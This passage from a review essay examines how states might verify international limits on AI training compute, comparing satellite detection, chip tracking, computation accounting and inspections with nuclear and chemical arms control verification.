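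Their other, stronger reply is that coarse readings are only one layer, and a violator would have to get past all the others. Baker and colleagues think each of their six layers could eventually be enough on its own. But the layers would not fail entirely independently, since a government that can pressure a data centre's engineers can also pressure potential whistleblowers.

A third reply is to collect more detailed evidence while keeping it secret. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose special monitoring hardware in data centres and a jointly verified computing centre that would check the records without revealing them to either side. They judge that states could not yet verify rules on data centre computing but probably could within a few years if they made a serious effort. Anyone who gives this reply largely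 concedes that coarse measurements are not enough, though the measurements still seem valuable for deciding which data centres to examine more closely.

### Finding undeclared data centres

None of these sensors helps with a data centre that monitors don't know about. But once they find one, they may not have to classify its work, because failing to declare it could itself break the agreement.

Large data centres are easy to spot in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit for detection at about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. A data centre of that size has large cooling towers, which are unusual on such a small site. In one test, software that looks for data centres in satellite images found every facility above 10 megawatts and missed four smaller ones.

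Below that size, data centres look increasingly like ordinary buildings. One with 1,000 H100s can use the same sort of cooling equipment as a hospital, hotel or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. In electricity records, a data centre's steady power use day and night resembles that of a smelter, paper mill or cryptocurrency mine. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency sites in the United States alone.

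Satellites would therefore be much more useful for enforcing a high threshold than a low one. A site with 1,000 H100s could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about a month, but would take almost 80 years to reach 10²⁷. The draft treaty would monitor groups of chips as small as 16 H100s, which no satellite could pick out. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think monitors could fully rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

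Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips or the machines and memory needed for them, so monitors could follow new chips from the factory to a declared data centre. This would also help monitors detect training spread across many small sites, which the Oxford report assumes will become practical.

Chips already in use are harder to trace. The research group Epoch AI could link 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million untraced. Most of those probably belong to ordinary businesses that nobody has asked about their chips. A new agreement would therefore start with many chips that are unregistered for innocent reasons, and states would need time to declare them before monitors could treat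 a missing declaration as suspicious.

Erben and colleagues suggest other ways to look for hidden training. Cloud companies could identify customers who rent large amounts of computing, as banks must identify theirs. Regulators could also test finished models and investigate any that performed much better than expected from their declared computation. But a model trained by a more efficient method would also perform better than expected. To tell whether a developer had found such a method or hidden a training run, regulators would have to go back to the records and the chips.

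## Which arms control methods carry over to AI training

Writers on AI verification most often use nuclear treaties as a model. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, with the inspectors who check compliance, the strongest precedents for binding rules on AI.

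*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) is the fullest comparison of verification methods. It examines how monitors have checked compliance with nuclear safeguards, missile treaties and test bans. It concludes that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable problems in verifying limits on large-scale AI training would be no worse than those nuclear monitors have already managed.

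Most of these comparisons concern accounting and inspection. No published work seems to compare the seismic methods for telling explosions from earthquakes with the methods for recognising AI training, although the two problems have a lot in common.

### Signatures that engineers can change

An underground explosion pushes rock outwards today just as it did in the 1960s, so seismologists can still use records from decades ago. They have had to correct their methods for new conditions, such as when North Korea's tests produced unusually strong surface waves.

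The signature of AI training depends much more on engineers' choices. Thousands of chips pause together about once a second because that has been an efficient way to train a large model. Newer methods need far less communication between chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a finding that startups have already used such methods to train models with up to 10 billion weights across several continents. Innocent activity changes too, because companies keep adopting new chips, models and software. A false alarm rate measured this year may therefore be wrong next year, even if nobody is trying to cheat.

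The extra arithmetic that training needs should be a more lasting sign of training, since a new type of chip would not remove it. But outside observers can't easily distinguish it from heavy inference.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares power monitoring with the environmental sampling that finds uranium particles, but the comparison is weak. The particles can remain for years, whereas a power meter, like a seismometer, has to be running at the time. Heavy electricity use also has many lawful causes, just as seismic signals have many innocent ones.

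*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) objects more broadly that arms control relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and that nobody has a comparable way to detect harm from an AI system before it happens. This is a fair objection when the task is predicting what a finished model will do. A limit on computation avoids part of the problem, because experts from both sides could check power readings or chip counts.

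### Making permitted work look different

Negotiators can also write rules that make lawful activity easier to recognise. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Baker explains that this treaty and later ones on long-range missiles restricted where equipment could be and required it to have distinguishing features or unique identifiers. Inspectors could then do most of their work by counting and measuring lengths. Hatz reports that a 2024 study by Hickey drew on the INF Treaty to argue that future AI agreements will need to make permitted and restricted systems easier to tell apart.

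Scher and Thiergart describe a way to do something similar in a data centre. The operator would divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and a slow connection to everything outside. The slow connection could carry answers to users but not the much larger flow of data needed to train efficiently across groups. Monitors would check the wiring and not have to see any code.

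Limiting the connection speed between chips, so that they can run inference but not large-scale training, may be the most useful idea to borrow from arms control, because monitors would no longer have to work out what every chip was doing. But a limit that separates the two now might not do so in a few years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports research in which large-scale training needed only about a hundredth of the usual connection speed.

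### Calibration and shared measurements

Researchers have not compared the two fields' calibration records either. The AI sets are not small in number of examples. Rahman and Tajdari's experiment with chip readings used 1,404 runs, while the Nevada study used 233 explosions and 130 earthquakes.

The Nevada explosions were real nuclear tests, many of them large. The AI examples are much less like the violations monitors would be looking for. Rahman and Tajdari's runs took about 117 chip-hours in total. A single run at the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations would take about 700,000 chip-hours on H100s, roughly 6,000 times as many.

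Because AI training is legal, researchers can make as many new examples of it as they can afford and repeat the work when new chips appear. This gives them a great advantage over seismologists, who have to rely on old nuclear tests and on chemical explosions like the one in Nevada in September 2026.

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly monitored explosions to check the seismic scales for their test sites. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving monitors temporary access to an operator's code, which could serve the same purpose for AI. The monitors could then record correctly labelled examples in the data centre they were monitoring. Kimpson found that a published classifier misjudged new recordings from the same type of chip, and such examples could help with that problem.

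Another proposal is for publicly funded computing centres to publish chip readings from real training runs, labelled with what each chip was doing. AI companies have large runs but probably won't label them for outsiders, and most academics who would share labels have only small runs. Public centres could provide labelled readings from large runs. Switzerland is a natural place to start, because its Alps supercomputer has more than 10,000 NVIDIA chips and researchers used it to train Apertus, a language model with public weights and training data.

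Open measurements would let many teams test their methods on the same records. In 1997, for example, outsiders used open seismic records from the Kevo station to show that the disputed tremor had not come from the Russian test site. But the waves reached Kevo without Russia's consent, while outsiders can see a data centre's chip readings only if the operator releases them. A voluntary archive would therefore mostly contain records from operators whom nobody suspects. It could show well what innocent computing looks like, but companies might also cite it as a reason to refuse stricter checks.

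### Counting chips and computation

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. According to Hatz, Sastry and colleagues (2024) also compare chips to uranium but note that chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive.

Counting chips should be easier than accounting for plutonium powder, because chips are separate items, like the sealed fuel assemblies at a power reactor. A correct count would match the records exactly, without the measurement error that makes a reprocessing plant's material unaccounted for (MUF) hard to interpret. Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting chips in data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less.

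A count of chips shows only how much computing an operator could have done. To enforce a limit on training, monitors would also have to account for the computation actually done, but they couldn't check it the way inspectors check a nuclear material balance. At the end of the year, a nuclear plant's staff measure the plutonium that is still there, which can expose mistakes in earlier records. Computation leaves no such stock, so in December monitors couldn't measure the work a chip did in March. They would depend on logs, meter readings and any files the operator kept. The IAEA can weigh Iran's uranium again if it regains access, but monitors might never be able to fill a gap in a data centre's records.

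However, monitors can repeat a computation, whereas they can't repeat a plutonium plant's past production. Baker and colleagues identify six reasons why the same inference job might give different results the second time, such as rounding errors that depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers. They think fairly simple methods could deal with all six. If so, a mismatch would be much clearer evidence of a violation than MUF is.

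For this to work, the operator would have to keep the original data. The team estimates that storing the data would add only about 0.01 per cent to the cost of processing it. But the data could include medical records or state secrets, so one of the team's suggestions is to keep it for only a few days. Monitors who became suspicious a month later could then no longer re-run the processing.

Nuclear accounting and chip accounting can both miss larger violations as the total being counted grows. A measurement error of 1 per cent is tolerable at a small reprocessing plant, but at a large one it can hide the loss of enough plutonium for many bombs. Baker and colleagues similarly warn that a small share of all AI computing could fall within the monitors' margin of error. As the world's supply of chips grows, any fixed limit on training becomes a smaller share of the total and harder to verify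 by chip accounting.

Harack and colleagues point out that the supply of chips is finite, so the more work operators can account for, the fewer chips could be doing hidden work. But monitors would need to know the total number of chips, and secret chip production would make the accounts misleading.

The IAEA asks whether a state's declarations are correct and whether they are complete. Baker and colleagues started their AI framework from these two questions. The nuclear record suggests that incomplete declarations are a greater danger than incorrect ones. Baker found no known case in which a state tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under comprehensive IAEA safeguards. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret nuclear facilities that the safeguards of the time failed to reveal. AI inspectors could likewise miss secret data centres if they concentrated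 on declared ones because their sensors worked best there.

### Protecting secrets during inspections

Chemical companies can use managed access to hide equipment and papers that have nothing to do with an inspection. AI companies would probably want even stronger protection, because anyone who copies a model's weights has the finished product, while a visitor who sees a tank of phosgene can't leave with it.

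Re-running AI work resembles the OPCW's practice of splitting chemical samples, since both let someone else check a result, though nobody seems to have compared the two. Digital copies are exact and don't decay, whereas the suspect chemical in the Al-Shifa soil breaks down within days. But sharing a model is riskier than sharing soil, because an outside laboratory could misuse or leak its copy. This is a reason to use the jointly verified data centre that Harack and colleagues propose, which might be in a neutral country.

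Baker and colleagues suggest that compliance tests could report only yes or no. OPCW inspectors accept a similar limit when they run their instruments in restricted mode, which hides a company's secrets but makes it harder to rule out a harmless chemical. A bare "no" from an AI test would likewise leave monitors unable to tell a violation from a clerical mistake. Baker and colleagues would let the tests reveal more when a result was ambiguous, though this would put secrets at greater risk.

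Past treaties give reasons for both hope and doubt. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against a verification agreement for the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. The convention still has no such agreement. But Baker points out that nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy plants are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Disclosing the locations of large data centres seems a smaller step, especially since Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies probably already know where they are.

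### Following up an alarm

Baker and colleagues set out how monitors might respond to an ambiguous finding. Monitors would first ask the operator for an explanation, perhaps through a standing commission of experts like those some arms control treaties have used. If the answer didn't satisfy them, they would test more of the suspect site's work and interview more of its staff. The team compares this with the IAEA's practice of having a plant's whole inventory remeasured, which is slow and expensive. Monitors could then ask to read the operator's code and, in an extreme case, demand that it switch off its chips during the investigation.

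The closer look at the site and its code would correspond to an on-site inspection under the test-ban treaty. But inspectors at a nuclear test site look for evidence that is hard to remove, such as an underground cavity. Files are easy to delete, so an AI inspection would depend heavily on records that monitors had already secured and on what the staff were willing to say.

Switching off the chips has no counterpart in seismic monitoring. It would stop a possible violation before anyone had confirmed it. But a false alarm could seriously harm an innocent company, so monitors should need strong evidence first.

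An operator might also refuse to cooperate. Baker and colleagues note that monitors could presume a refusal indicates a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation. This would discourage stalling, but an operator can refuse for reasons other than hiding a violation. Harack and colleagues write, for example, that Saddam Hussein kept obstructing UN inspectors because he worried they might expose his security apparatus to foreign enemies.

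### A limit that negotiators choose

The test-ban treaty prohibits every nuclear explosion, so monitors need to show only that one took place. A compute threshold is a number that negotiators pick, so monitors would also need to show that a training run exceeded it. The closest nuclear precedent is the 150-kiloton limit of 1974. Everyone agreed that the Soviet explosions had happened, but they disagreed for years about their size.

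Baker and colleagues decline to define large-scale computing by a precise number because no particular amount is known to be especially important. Small differences in computation usually make only small differences to a model's performance. A run 5 per cent above a limit would violate it but would probably be hardly more dangerous than a lawful run just below it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* defends focusing on computation by comparing computation to fissile material, whose quantity influences a weapon's yield. It cites a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computation used to train a model and the model's scores on standard tests. This is good evidence that computation is a useful measure of ability at a given time. But a compute threshold goes out of date as training methods improve, whereas the amount of plutonium a bomb needs stays much the same.

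*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that regulators would have to keep adjusting the limits on computation and eventually test the models directly. They would then face the problem the limits were meant to avoid, which is the lack of objective tests.

### Copies and the time to respond

Inspectors who find missing plutonium can weigh it and lock it away, but if they find a forbidden model, they can't be sure they have every copy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats this as one of the main limits of the nuclear analogy, although it notes that copying the largest models may be somewhat easier to detect because they take up terabytes. Finding a violation late is therefore less useful for AI than for nuclear material.

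Harack and colleagues explain that states base the frequency of inspections partly on "break out time", roughly how long a country would need to make a nuclear weapon. Monthly checks, which suit separated plutonium, would come far too late to stop a training run that passed the draft treaty's limit in three days. Baker and colleagues estimate that checking twice as often would cost about twice as much. They see limited value in checking a few hours sooner if governments would then take days to decide what to do.

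The institutions may take even longer to build. The IAEA's model agreement on inspections dates from the early 1970s, more than a decade after the agency's founding. Negotiators took decades to solve the verification problem for chemical weapons. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that developing monitoring features for chips and installing them widely would take six to eight years or more. Harack and colleagues give a more hopeful estimate of a few years, which relies on separate monitoring equipment in data centres.

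### Optimists and sceptics

Optimists argue that large-scale training, like uranium enrichment, needs big and distinctive facilities. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* holds that monitors can detect AI data centres much as they detect nuclear plants. Wasil and colleagues think infrared images could reveal a data centre's heat even if the building were hidden from view. They also note that the IAEA already uses satellite images to check what states tell it and to plan inspections.

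Baker adds that the strongest verification system for each kind of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure. For example, the test-ban network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. This record is encouraging, but North Korea announced its tests, so detecting them is weak evidence of how well the network would detect a hidden one. Baker also describes the IAEA's stronger safeguards as nearly untested against secret weapons programmes. In 2021, the agency was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states under those safeguards had undeclared nuclear material or activities.

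His optimism also depends on engineers first developing secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and on states setting up a modest monitoring system that they could expand later. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before they inspected long-range ones, but AI has no comparable first agreement yet.

Hatz collects the sceptics' main objections. AI is software with many civilian uses, private companies lead its development, it changes quickly, and governments disagree about how dangerous it is. The usual reply to the first is that monitors can track chips, which are physical objects from a few factories. This is a good answer for large new training runs, but not for model weights already in circulation. The objection about private companies seems weak, because the OPCW has inspected privately owned chemical plants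 for decades. The speed of change is much more serious, since it affects the signatures, the thresholds and the time available to build institutions.

Disagreement about the danger is mainly a political obstacle. Boudreaux and colleagues, cited by Hatz, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both saw a benefit in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Harack and colleagues describe a pessimistic reading of history in which states have never significantly restrained an important military technology for which they had no substitute.

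Hatz argues that the analogy is useful even where it fails, because negotiators can avoid copying nuclear methods that wouldn't work for AI. This is a sensible reason to study nuclear history, but it does not answer the sceptics who doubt that states could verify an AI agreement.

Mueller makes the most sweeping objection, arguing that AI computing is just distributed computing, so governing it would require controlling computing in general. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls this the strongest sceptical position. The objection seems overstated for now, because the largest training runs still use specialised chips that very few companies can make. But the paper warns that if training across scattered sites keeps improving, large runs could become much harder to detect physically within a decade.
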